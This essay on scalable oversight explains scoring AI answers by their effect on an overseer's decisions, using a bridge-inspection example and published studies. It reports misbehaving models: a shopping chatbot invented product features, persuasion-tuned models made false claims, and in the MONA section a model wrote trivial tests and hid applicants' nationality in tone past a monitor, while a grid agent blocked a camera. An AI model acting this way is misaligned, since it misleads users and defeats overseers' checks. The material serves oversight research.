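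### Working out what the evaluator believed

Developers could also leave the overseer's mistakes uncorrected and account for them when interpreting her ratings. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, illustrated this with an experiment in which people watched a video of a simulated robot hand. Sometimes the hand was only in front of a ball but looked as if it was grasping it, and people gave it good ratings. If developers know that people believed the hand was grasping the ball, they can still infer from those ratings that people want it to do so, and can reward grasping during training instead of the misleading pose.

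In the mathematical model, a rating is the sum of the features an evaluator believes are present, each multiplied by how much she values it. Suppose the bridge overseer cares about whether an answer rests on a measurement and how many pages it has. She gives 8 to a one-page answer and 6 to a three-page answer, believing that both rest on measurements, so each page subtracts 1 point and a measurement adds 9. If the one-page answer in fact contains no measurement, its corrected reward is −1 instead of 8.

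The calculation works only if her beliefs vary enough. If she had seen only one-page answers and thought that all of them rested on measurements, her 8 could mean that a measurement is worth 8 and a page is worth 0, or that a measurement is worth 9 and a page is worth −1. Lang and Forré proved that the ambiguity disappears when her beliefs about what she sees cover, in a precise algebraic sense, all the combinations of features that can occur.

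But the developer also has to know what each answer really contains. Somebody had to know that the robot hand wasn't touching the ball, just as somebody would have to know that the agent invented its growth rate. Lang and Forré recognized that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly, and suggested approximating them using the internal representations of a large AI model. Their work is theoretical and leaves that step for later experiments. The earlier simulation in which belief modelling improved an agent's behaviour used an exact model of the overseer.

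### Judges who are much weaker than the agent

In the exchange published by MIRI, Yudkowsky doubted that weak judges could withstand a far more intelligent agent. He gave the example of judges who ask for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Running the program shows whether it solves the puzzle, but not whether it also uses the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. Checking that an answer does what the judges asked is much easier than checking that it does nothing else.

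Christiano's answer was the smarter overseer described earlier, with insight into the agent's thinking. One way to provide that insight might be to train a system that generates explanations and shares its parameters with the agent, so that it can use what the agent has learned. Separately, he wanted methods for finding the situations in which an agent is most likely to behave badly. He accepted that his approach depended on both, and said that a proof that either was impossible would largely convince him the approach was doomed.

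Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether many limited helpers can together understand what a more capable agent understands. Yudkowsky doubted that people who could just about learn algebra in a day could, by passing work to one another, invent an advanced optimization method that has no simple explanation. He thought they might follow a procedure that produced it, but nobody would understand it well enough to notice harm. Christiano thought the question should be tested with experiments on simple tasks where their expectations differed. The results on reward models and critics do not settle the disagreement, because the researchers could check the answers.

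### Which marks a better judge can discount

A better judge can most easily discount features that can vary without changing an answer's substance, such as length, jargon and vague lists of topics. Confident wording is only partly such a feature, because an honest hedge is useful and a correction has to preserve it. The developer must also measure these features together in the trained agent's answers, since suppressing length can make the wording more confident.

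Rewording an answer does not expose false detail or false novelty, so these need a different remedy. A critic can show that a measurement is missing or find the paper behind a renamed method, and the overseer can then confirm what it found. If the records are incomplete or the source is unknown, she still has to rely on the agent's word.

Agreement with the overseer is the hardest to discount of the marks that researchers have tested. It is a fault only when she is wrong, and she judges the answer using the same beliefs. Selective omission is also hard to catch, because an answer that leaves out the decisive reading may contain no faulty sentence for a critic to challenge. Even an overseer who has learned to ignore every known mark may overrate an accurate answer that would not improve her decision.

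## Scoring an answer by the decision or prediction that follows

An overseer who can't tell how informative an answer is can still use it to make a decision or prediction, and someone can later check how well she did. An effect score needs only that check, so she doesn't have to say whether the answer was detailed, new or convincing.

### The procedure

Collecting one effect score takes five steps:

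1. The developer picks a question whose result is hidden from the overseer but available to the developer, either now or later.
2. The overseer makes her decision, or states a probability, without the agent's answer.
3. She reads the answer.
4. She decides or forecasts again.
5. The developer calculates the payoff or proper score of both responses and rewards the agent with the difference.

If *a₀* is her choice before reading answer *m*, *aₘ* her choice afterwards and *s* the true state, the reward is

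u(aₘ, s) − u(a₀, s)

For forecasts, a proper scoring rule replaces the payoff *u*. The agent's answer can't change what she decided beforehand, so the first term alone would rank the possible answers to a question in the same order. Subtracting the second term gives the agent no credit for questions she would have got right without its help. The score doesn't depend on how an answer changed her choice, so it also rewards an agent that steers her to the right option without informing her.

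Instead of step 2, the developer can give the answer to some people chosen at random, give nothing to the others, and compare their average results. This is the only option when working through a question once would spoil it for a second attempt. It also avoids a side effect of asking for an early decision, which is that an overseer who has just committed to a forecast may read the answer more critically than usual, and the agent would get credit for the better result. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Green and Chen in which people did best when they made a preliminary decision before seeing a system's recommendation.

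### Two answers about a crack

The bridge overseer gave a 4 to the honest reply that the records were too sparse to show how fast the crack was growing, and an 8 to the invented figure of 0.31 millimetres a year.

Suppose such slow growth would make a defect unlikely, and the agent invents a reassuring figure whatever the bearing's condition. The invented figure lowers her probability of a defect from 0.30 to 0.10, so she leaves the bearing alone. After the honest reply, her probability stays at 0.30 and she repairs the bearing, as she would have without advice. Leaving the bearing alone then costs her 10 more on average than repairing it, as with the twelve irrelevant pages.

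| Reply | Judgment score | Her choice | Average effect on costs | Average effect on log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The records are too sparse to tell" | 4 | repair | 0 | 0 |
| "0.31 millimetres a year" | 8 | leave | −10 | −0.15 nats |

The effect score ranks the honest reply first. That reply scores 0 here because it changed nothing, but it could score higher. Suppose she can pay 2 for a measurement that is right 90 per cent of the time, and she orders it only because she learned from the reply that the records could not settle the question. The measurement is worth 10.2 to her before the fee, so the reply scores 8.2.

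Testing the two answers on a single bearing would usually rank them wrongly. Seven times in ten the bearing is sound, so the invented figure earns 20 and the honest reply earns 0. Training discourages inventing figures only because the occasional loss of 80 outweighs these gains over many bearings, so the developer has to pay for many cases.

### A slower evaluation in place of the truth

In iterated amplification, nobody knows the true answer to most of the questions. But the amplified overseer wants each subanswer to help her answer a larger question, and her answer to that larger question can serve as the decision in step 4. The developer compares what she concludes when she has the subanswer to what she concludes when she doesn't.

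A slower, more careful evaluation can substitute for the true answer. The developer might randomly pick one in fifty of the larger questions and have someone spend a week on each, using more copies of the agent, outside experts and new measurements. If this evaluation produces a probability, the developer can use it to calculate the expected payoff of the overseer's decision, or the expected log score of her forecast.

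Suppose an engineer spends a week with a gauge and puts the probability of a defect at 0.35. Leaving the bearing then has an expected cost of 35 and repairing it costs 20, so the invented growth rate scores −15 and the honest reply scores 0. Using a probability also makes the score depend less on luck, because the invented rate still scores −15 if the bearing later turns out to be sound.

However, the agent now earns its reward by moving the overseer towards the slow evaluator's opinion, even if that opinion is wrong. If the week-long evaluation relies on copies of the same agent and they repeat the invented figure, it might arrive at 0.05. Leaving the bearing would then appear to save 15, and the agent would earn 15 for inventing the figure. The slow evaluation therefore needs evidence that the agent did not supply, such as the gauge reading.

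Comparing the overseer's conclusion with and without one subanswer can also misallocate credit. If two copies report the decisive reading, removing either report makes no difference, so neither gets any credit. The developer could avoid this by adding the subanswers one at a time in random order and crediting each for the improvement it makes when added.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a system that asks a user a series of small questions and uses the replies to write a requirements document. Its training reward combined the user's reaction to each step, a language model's estimate of how much the step had gained, and a score for how well the finished document matched what the user wanted. Training on this combination produced documents that matched better than training on the user's reaction alone, though the latter was more stable. Only the score for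 the finished document resembles an effect score, because the estimated gain of each step was still a judgment. The researchers added that estimate because the document is scored only at the end.

### Whether people prefer what helps them

If people reliably preferred the answers that helped them most, judgment scores would measure helpfulness as well as decision scores do, for less money. Designers of *explainable AI*, systems that give reasons for their recommendations, long assumed this and asked users which explanations they trusted. Buçinca and colleagues tested the assumption with 24 photographs of meals. People had to say whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients in each meal. A simulated AI system recommended an answer and was right 75 per cent of the time.

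The system explained half of its recommendations with four photographs of similar meals, and the other half with a list of the main ingredients it had recognized. Of the 65 people who saw both, 63 per cent preferred the lists, 65 per cent trusted them more and 68 per cent found them more helpful. But when the recommendation was wrong, people answered correctly 63 per cent of the time with the photographs and 48 per cent with the lists. In one case the system mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which anyone could notice by comparing the pictures.

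When the recommendation was right, people did about equally well with either explanation, so their overall accuracy hardly differed. An effect score averaged over all the meals would have shown no clear difference between the explanations, though the ratings did. If the system had been wrong half the time and people had reacted to its errors as they did in the study, accuracy would have been about 71 per cent with the photographs and 65 per cent with the other explanation. How much an explanation helps therefore depends on how often the system is wrong.

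The experiment also included a comparison group of eighteen people with no AI system, who were right 46 per cent of the time. People who saw only the system's recommendations were right 68 per cent of the time, and those who also saw explanations were right 74 per cent of the time. Recommendations alone therefore raised accuracy by 22 percentage points, and recommendations with explanations raised it by 28, though the groups without explanations were small. Even with explanations, people were no more accurate than the system alone.

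In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted the system's decisions instead of judging the meals themselves, and 62 per cent preferred the photographs. So people's preferences depended on what they were using the explanations for, and a rating collected in one task could mislead a developer about another.

In these experiments, people made the decisions, and the researchers measured the effect but didn't use it to train anything. The participants knew less than the system about the fat in a meal, just as an overseer would know less than a more capable agent. But many of the system's mistakes were visible in a photograph, so the result is an optimistic guide to errors that an overseer cannot see.

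Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*. Four language models wrote plans for 300 maths and trivia questions, two for each question, without revealing the answers. The 126 participants first chose the plan they thought would help them more. Each then received one of the two at random and had three minutes to follow it step by step with a calculator or a search engine.

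Some participants were better at such questions than others, so the researchers estimated skill and difficulty together, using a method from educational testing. The probability that a person answers correctly at the first attempt is

1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)))

where *θ* is the person's skill, *β* the difficulty of the question when using a particular plan, and *γ* how sharply success depends on skill. A similar formula covered the time that correct answers took. Because both plans in a pair are for the same question, the one with the lower *β* is the more helpful.

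The table shows how often each possible source of feedback picked the plan that helped people more. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Source of feedback | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| People's preferences | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o's preferences | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Six reward models' scores | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
| Success of a GPT-4o agent following the plans | 57.3% | 62.7% |

Only about seven people followed each plan, so the wrong plan was probably sometimes labelled more helpful, which would pull every figure towards 50 per cent. If three in four labels were right, for example, people's true success rate for trivia would be about 61 per cent. But in a comparison that does not depend on the labels, people did about as well with a plan they had rejected as with one they had chosen, so their choices did not reflect personal knowledge of what suited them.

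In one question, participants had to work out a basketball player's average number of three-point shots, given that she scored 345 points in 15 games. Most people preferred the plan that found season totals and divided at the end, but only 30 per cent of those who used it got the answer right. Everyone who used the other plan, which worked out the points per game first, got it right. In a trivia question about a New Zealand cricket team, people preferred a plan with a single search, but the search returned an irrelevant page for one of them, which nobody could have foreseen by reading the plan.

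People tended to choose shorter plans, though they usually prefer longer text. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), for example, responses one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher. People may want shorter text when they are about to follow it than when they are only going to rate it, but neither preference shows which text would help them.

Balepur and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts that used the least helpful plans. In most of them, the plan's steps were valid but the person or the AI agent carried them out badly. A reward for correct content would not have reflected this problem, but an effect score does, because an answer that the overseer cannot use gets no credit, however accurate it is.

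The study measured how plans affected real people but did not train a model on those effects. Its comparisons between plans are more reliable than its comparison of having a supplied plan with having none, because the people who worked without one had chosen to write their own. The models that wrote the plans had not been trained to win these particular votes, and such training could widen the gap between what people prefer and what helps them. Participants who could hardly tell which plan would help them with school mathematics would probably do no better at judging advice on a transit system.

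### Feedback after the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained a model on feedback collected after a decision's consequences. In their main experiment, a chatbot advises a customer who needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer then buys one product or none.

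Ordinary training collects a satisfaction rating at this point. Liang and colleagues instead had a language model simulate what happened next, such as the customer discovering that the television was not 8K, and collected the rating afterwards. They called this *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model simulated the customer, the evaluator and the world, while smaller Llama models served as the chatbot.

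The researchers also calculated how well the customer had really done. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. For a product with the feature, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product scored 1. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers scored −0.71. Customers of a chatbot trained on ratings given after the outcome scored 0.18.

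Two hundred people then used two versions of a chatbot, one trained in each way, on ten shopping problems. The ratings are on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How well the customer did | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

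Before the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to choose the one that left customers much better off. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings had learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

Liang and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument for waiting. Suppose an evaluator sees *N* steps of consequences, each later step counts *γ* times as much as the one before, and the payoff of a step can vary by at most *D*. The consequences she has not seen can then change the comparison between two answers by at most

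γᴺ⁺¹ D / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and D = 1, this limit is 9 when she sees no later steps, about 1.1 after 20 and less than 0.05 after 50. Waiting longer soon makes the error small, provided she correctly judges what she has seen, but for a transit system each step might be a year.

The method still does not score the effect of the advice, because the evaluator rates the service instead of comparing the customer's decision with the one they would have made alone. This matters when advice makes someone miss an opportunity. In the test with people, participants who bought nothing received no further information. A chatbot that wrongly told them no suitable television existed would have left them up to 1 point worse off, but they would have had no reason to lower their rating.

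The decision-makers were simulated during training, though the final test used people. Simulating consequences for a more capable agent is a problem because the simulator has to know what would happen. Liang and colleagues argued that even the agent's own model of the world could do this, because the simulation leaves out the conversation, so sounding optimistic cannot improve the simulated outcome. When the 7-billion-parameter chatbot's own model simulated the world, its customers still scored 0.12. Leaving out the conversation protects against exaggeration but not against honest mistakes. For example, an agent that overestimates the capacity of a transit design will recommend the design and then simulate trains that are never full.

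### Rewarding the reader's forecast

A year earlier, Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, had trained a model on the accuracy of its readers' predictions. They wanted to reward a model according to how its users' decisions turned out, but considered it too difficult to trace the effect of a text on a reader's later decision and its payoff. They used predictions instead because these are easier to score, and a good prediction is useful for many decisions.

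One training method turns trivia questions with known answers into requests for a paragraph on the topic. The model writes the paragraph, and a reader uses it to assign probabilities to possible answers to the original question. The model's reward is the reader's log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability she assigns to the right answer. A probability of 0.8 gives a reward of −0.22, and a probability of 0.1 gives −2.30.

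Before starting reinforcement learning, Band and colleagues had to train the model to express uncertainty. They generated many paragraphs on the same topic and had another language model summarize them, with a confidence for each claim based on how many of the paragraphs contained it. They then trained the model on these summaries.

Asking people for every forecast would have cost too much, so a pair of small models took the reader's place in training. One extracted the possible answers from the paragraph, and the other gave each a probability. These probabilities did not have to add up to 1, which created a loophole, because a paragraph that made the artificial reader certain of several incompatible answers would earn too much. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty of

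λ × |1 − sum of the probabilities|

with *λ* greater than 1. Doubling every probability raises the log score by ln 2, or about 0.69, but costs more than 1 in penalty.

Tests of the result used both people and simulated readers. The main measure was *calibration error*, the average gap between how confident readers were and how often they were right. If readers are 80 per cent confident in a group of answers and right about half of them, the gap for that group is 30 percentage points. Readers of the trained model's paragraphs had a much lower calibration error than readers of paragraphs from a model rewarded for correctness alone, and were at least as accurate. The advantage also appeared with simulated readers on science and biomedical questions, which the model had not been trained on.

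Calibration error can be low even if the paragraphs told readers nothing new. If a reader already knows that three in ten bearings of a certain type are defective, an agent that repeats this figure for every such bearing leaves her perfectly calibrated but no better informed. Band and colleagues checked for this and found that readers' confidence varied widely and matched their accuracy at each level of confidence. The log score used in training also penalizes uninformative answers, because it rises when the reader can tell defective bearings from sound ones.

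The model also wrote biographies, which the researchers scored claim by claim. Even the version trained only on the summaries was more accurate on these than the model rewarded for correctness. Band and colleagues attributed this partly to the summary-trained version making less precise claims, which are easier to get right. Counting correct claims rewards such vagueness, but using the log score of a reader who needs one specific fact doesn't, because a vague paragraph leaves her guessing.

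The readers in this study were models during training and both models and people in the tests. The researchers told them to ignore what they already knew, so that they would imitate users who depend heavily on the model. The reward therefore covers everything in a paragraph, not just what it adds to the reader's knowledge. An overseer with some expertise would need the forecast from step 2, made with her own knowledge. Otherwise, the agent could earn full marks for telling her what she already knew.

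Other researchers have used proper scoring rules without a reader. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains a model to state an answer and the probability that it is right, and scores the model on both. According to the summary of the theory in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), a model scores best under a suitable rule when it gives its most probable answer and an honest probability. This method is easier than measuring a reader's forecasts, but it doesn't measure what the reader concludes. The agent could state an honest probability of 0.79 and add so much reassurance that the bridge overseer left the bearing alone.

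### Models in the reader's place

Liang and Band both used simulated readers in training, and their tests with people suggest that simulated readers can stand in for real ones. In shopping and trivia, however, using an answer mostly means finding a stated fact in it. Following a plan takes more skill, and Balepur and colleagues' results for plans are less encouraging. The plan that worked better for a GPT-4o agent also worked better for people in only 57 per cent of maths questions and 63 per cent of trivia questions. For trivia, the GPT-4o agent's performance was the best predictor they tested, but an agent trained on it would often learn to write plans that suit GPT-4o rather than people.

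The problem doesn't arise when the user is itself a model, as when one AI system prepares work for another. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), a planner writes out reasoning, and a second model, the executor, uses it to write code. The planner's full reward depends on whether the final program works, how good the reasoning is in itself, and how much the reasoning improves the executor's results (an effect score).

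The researchers removed or replaced parts of this reward and retrained the planner each time. With the full reward, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 54.9 on coding benchmarks. Without the measured improvement, it averaged 51.6, and it did no better when a language model's judgment replaced the measurement. They thought the judge's scores were too poorly calibrated to train on. But the average also fell, to 52.7, when they kept the measured improvement and removed the check on whether the program worked. They concluded that the improvement is a useful signal but should not replace the check on final success.

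This is the most direct evidence that training on the effect of a piece of work can beat training on a judgment of it. The evidence comes from one kind of task, in which tests settle whether a program works and no person had to understand the reasoning. The result applies more readily to the copies in an amplified team than to the person they advise.

### Questions that nobody can check

The experiments that scored answers by their effect on a decision or prediction all used questions whose answers the researchers knew. If an agent knew more than anyone who could check it, its developer would have to train it on questions with known answers and hope that it stayed informative on the others.

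Some evidence suggests that it might. Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot only on shopping conversations and then tested it on unrelated questions designed to reveal invented facts. Its average accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate ratings. The model that Band and colleagues trained on trivia also wrote better-calibrated biographies. These were small models that had probably acquired general habits of honesty or caution. But an agent that can predict which results the developer will check could give informative answers to those questions and merely impressive ones to the rest.

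The developer can make the checks harder to predict by choosing which questions to evaluate only after the agent has answered. Unchecked answers should then earn no reward. If they earned a judgment score instead, and the developer checked one answer in fifty, an agent that gained 1 point for each unchecked invention would have to lose more than 49 points on the checked one for inventing answers to result in a net loss. In the example of the crack, it would lose 15 points in the slow evaluation.

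Random selection works only among questions that somebody could check. An agent could easily tell that nobody will know for ten years whether its transit system was good.

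## Changing a decision and improving it

An answer can greatly change an overseer's decision without improving it. The effect score accounts for this by comparing her conclusion with the truth. A developer who skips that comparison, perhaps because the truth is hard to find, ends up rewarding answers for influencing her, whether or not they lead her to a better decision.

If the developer rewards the agent for how far its answer moves the bridge overseer's belief, the agent gets the most reward by calling every bearing defective. The overseer starts with a 0.30 chance of a defect and trusts the agent to be right 90 per cent of the time, so "defective" moves her belief by 0.49 and "sound" by only 0.25. If the developer instead rewards the agent whenever the overseer changes her decision, the agent gets the most reward by calling every bearing sound, because she would have repaired them all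 without advice.

| What the agent reports | Average movement of belief | Decisions changed | Average saving | Average effect on log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it found | 0.34 | 66% | 10.2 | +0.32 nats |
| Always "defective" | 0.49 | 0% | 0 | −0.56 nats |
| Always "sound" | 0.25 | 100% | −10 | −0.35 nats |

Only the last two columns use the bearing's true condition, and only they rank honest reporting first. A false alarm about a sound bearing moves her belief about twice as far as the truth would, because it is more surprising, but she loses 1.22 nats from it, whereas she would have gained 0.31 from the truth. She would soon stop trusting an agent that called every bearing defective, but one that exaggerated occasionally could keep her trust for much longer.

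### Persuasion with and without accuracy

In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion on questions with right answers. People took a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers privately told the persuader which answer to argue for, right or wrong. Some questions were forecasts, which the researchers scored two weeks later.

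People working alone got 70.2 per cent of the questions right. Those paired with Claude got 82.4 per cent right when it argued for the right answer and 55.1 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. A reward for influence would have been positive in both cases, but an effect score would have been 12.2 points in the first and −15.1 in the second. Averaged over the two cases, people with Claude did slightly worse than people alone. Yet their average confidence was 78.9 per cent, compared with 66.5 per cent for people alone, even though they knew Claude's advice might not be helpful.

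Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, came close to rewarding models simply for changing people's opinions. Almost 77,000 adults in the UK discussed political issues with language models instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. With open models, this increased the shift in opinion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

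Accuracy fell much further when the researchers told models to rely on facts and evidence. That instruction was the most persuasive of eight strategies, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when models were just told to be persuasive. It led a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 to make more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The false claims do not seem to have persuaded people, since another model told to make up information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

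Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with competitive debaters and professional persuaders. The AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across 13 conditions, the number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, though also fewer hedges, so a confident tone was not the reason for its advantage.

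The listeners were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up (0.05). False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with the listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. An overseer who rates an answer by how much she feels she has learned would therefore reward both true and false claims.

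Political opinions have no agreed correct answers, so neither of these larger studies can show whether anyone's opinion became better or worse. The same problem arises with donations, even though researchers can measure them exactly. In the 2026 study, people who talked to an AI system gave a children's charity 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who talked to professional fundraisers, but this difference doesn't show whether they were right to give more. The size of an effect also depends on when researchers measure it. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months after a political conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

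### Steering a rational reader with true reports

An overseer who reasons perfectly and hears only the truth can still be steered. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), where a sender controls what to investigate and a reader knows how the investigation works.

Suppose an agent wants the overseer to leave the bearing alone and can choose how to test it. It picks a test that all sound bearings and seven in twelve defective ones pass. The overseer knows these pass rates, and the agent always reports the result truthfully. A pass lowers the chance of a defect from 0.30 to 0.20, the point at which she is indifferent between repairing the bearing and leaving it, and a very slightly stricter test would make her prefer to leave it. Seven in eight bearings pass, so she leaves that many alone, although three in ten of all bearings are defective.

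She gains nothing from the lenient test, because leaving a bearing that passed costs her as much on average as repairing it. A perfect test would lead her to leave only 70 per cent of the bearings and save her 14. A reward for changed decisions therefore favours the lenient test, while the effect score gives it 0 and the perfect test 14. The lenient test does improve her forecasts, by 0.17 nats compared with 0.61 for the perfect test, but not enough to improve her repair decisions.

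She also loses nothing on average, because she knows the pass rates. If the agent secretly passed more of the defective bearings, a passed bearing would have more than a 0.20 chance of being defective. She would still leave it alone, and the effect score would turn negative.

### Bare instructions

The effect score on a single decision rewards the right choice, whatever led to it. If the 90 per cent agent says "repair it" instead of "defective" and "leave it" instead of "sound", an overseer who obeys still saves 10.2. A page of reasons would score lower if it took time to read or led her to overrule good advice, so training on this score could teach the agent to give orders rather than reasons.

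Obeying an agent with a good record is often sensible, but an order gives her no way to catch the agent's mistakes and may be useless if circumstances change. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) explains that a scoring rule gives an action meaning by determining which beliefs make that action best. From "Repair it," she can infer only that the chance of a defect is above 0.2, and only while the costs stay the same.

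The developer can deal with this by setting the costs after the agent has written its answer. Suppose that half of the bearings the agent wants repaired have a 0.25 chance of a defect and the other half have a 0.95 chance. At a repair cost of 20, the overseer should repair them all, so knowing each bearing's chance wouldn't change her decision. At a repair cost of 40, if the agent had told her only "repair it", she would put the chance at 0.60 for every bearing and repair them all, at 40 each. If the agent had told her the chances, she would leave the first half alone, and her average cost per bearing would fall to 32.5.

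A probability alone would work as well here as a full explanation. To reward reasons, the developer has to ask about things the reasons would help her predict, such as whether the neighbouring bearings have the same fault. Reasons can also improve the original decision if they expose bad advice. For example, the photographs of similar meals could reveal that the system had mistaken one dish for another.

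### Predictions that bring about their own outcome

Scoring a forecast against the outcome works only if the answer did not influence the outcome. For example, an answer can influence whether the council closes the bridge next month, but not whether a bearing is already cracked.

Suppose the chance of a closure is 0.30 and the overseer forecasts 0.30. An accurate report would not change her forecast, so the agent would earn nothing. Suppose instead that the agent gives her an alarming report and she passes it on to the council. This raises the chance of a closure to 0.98, and she changes her forecast to 0.98. Her new forecast is exactly right, and the agent earns 1.09 nats on average for causing an unnecessary closure. About half of that reward arises because the alarm makes her first forecast score much worse, and that score is subtracted from the score of her new forecast.

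*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes competition between predictors as a remedy. If two agents forecast the closure and each receives its own score minus the other's, neither gains by making the outcome easier to predict, because that raises both scores equally. This requires a rival that can foresee the effect of the alarm. A weaker rival would miss that effect and score worse, as the overseer's first forecast did.

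The developer could instead score only forecasts about facts that are already settled, such as what a gauge will show, but this rules out many of the questions people most want answered. A score based on the overseer's payoffs is safer than one based on her forecasts if those payoffs include the loss from an unnecessary closure.

### When she sees only the result of her choice

An overseer who chooses between two repair methods will never learn how the method she rejects would have turned out. Suppose the agent believes that method A has a 0.6 chance of lasting ten years and method B has a 0.05 chance. The overseer picks whichever method the agent rates higher, and the developer later gives the agent the log score of its forecast for that method.

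If the agent is honest, she picks A, and its expected score is −0.67. If it claims that A has a 0.01 chance of success and tells the truth about B, she picks B, so nobody tests the false claim about A. The agent's expected score rises to −0.20, because B is almost certain to fail and is therefore easy to predict.

*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) describes Chen and Kash's model of this problem, in which a standard proper scoring rule does not lead to truthful reports. *Joint Scoring Rules* explains a more specific result that Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010. If the decision-maker consults one expert and always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats the options alike can ensure that she gets the best one.

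One solution is to pay the agent a share of what she gains. *Decentralised Update Selection with Semi-Strategic Experts* (2022) describes this approach in connection with work by Oesterheld and Conitzer. If a lasting repair is worth 100 to her and the agent's share is 1 per cent, the agent expects 0.6 from A and 0.05 from B, so it has no reason to disparage A. The payoff form of the effect score already works this way, but the forecast form still has the problem.

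Competition can fix the problem when the answers are forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* proves that when at least two agents compete for a fixed total score, a decision-maker who uses the most favourable forecast for each option chooses the best option in any equilibrium. If one agent claims that A has a 0.01 chance, a rival can say 0.6. The overseer then picks A, and the first agent expects to score about 2.1 nats less than its rival.

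She could also choose at random, giving every option some chance, and divide each score by the chance of choosing that option. The agent's expected total would no longer depend on which option she favours, so the agent would gain nothing by steering her. But she would occasionally have to order the repair she expects to fail.

A share of the decision maker's gains is enough to motivate the agent only if the agent has no other interest in her choice. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) presents scoring rules for experts who benefit directly from some decisions. To offset such a benefit, a developer needs some idea of its size, and may not have one if earlier training has given the agent preferences of its own.

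### Rewarding results gives the agent a reason to produce them

Rewarding an agent for results creates a different danger when the agent can act as well as write. For example, an agent that orders inspections in one round and gives advice in the next could order lenient inspections so that its reassuring advice later appears correct. The overseer might see nothing wrong with either step.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action to maximize

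reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps

Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the second term:

reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

The approval is her estimate of how much the step will help later, made without seeing its results. The agent can still learn to make long plans, but only from her predictions of what will help. It gains nothing from preparing a later trick unless the preparation looks good to her.

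In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. Under MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on thorough tests it had not seen.

In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described an English applicant's finances more sceptically than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant, and the monitor that checked for mentions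 of nationality did not detect this. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality. In a third experiment, in a simple simulated grid, an agent given ordinary training learned to block a camera so that it could collect a reward twice, while an agent trained with MONA did not.

Farquhar and colleagues then made the approval depend on results. They gave each rewritten application to a frozen copy of the decision-making model and rewarded the rewrite according to the resulting decision. This reward is essentially an effect score for a summary, and under it the agent went back to hiding nationality in its tone. Its summaries improved the decisions by the measure used, but through information that the developers had forbidden. Farquhar and colleagues have the same worry about ratings collected after simulated consequences, the method that Liang and colleagues used for shopping advice.

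But approval given in advance is still a judgment score and has the same weaknesses. Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA cannot fix an answer that wins approval in a single step, such as one that flatters the user's beliefs. If an agent gives one answer and does nothing more, MONA has no later rewards to remove, so it does not protect against an invented growth rate for a crack. The effect score does protect against this, and the agent has little opportunity to tamper with the result when the bearing's condition is already fixed and somebody else does the measuring. The case for MONA is strongest for agents that take many steps and can influence how people check their work.

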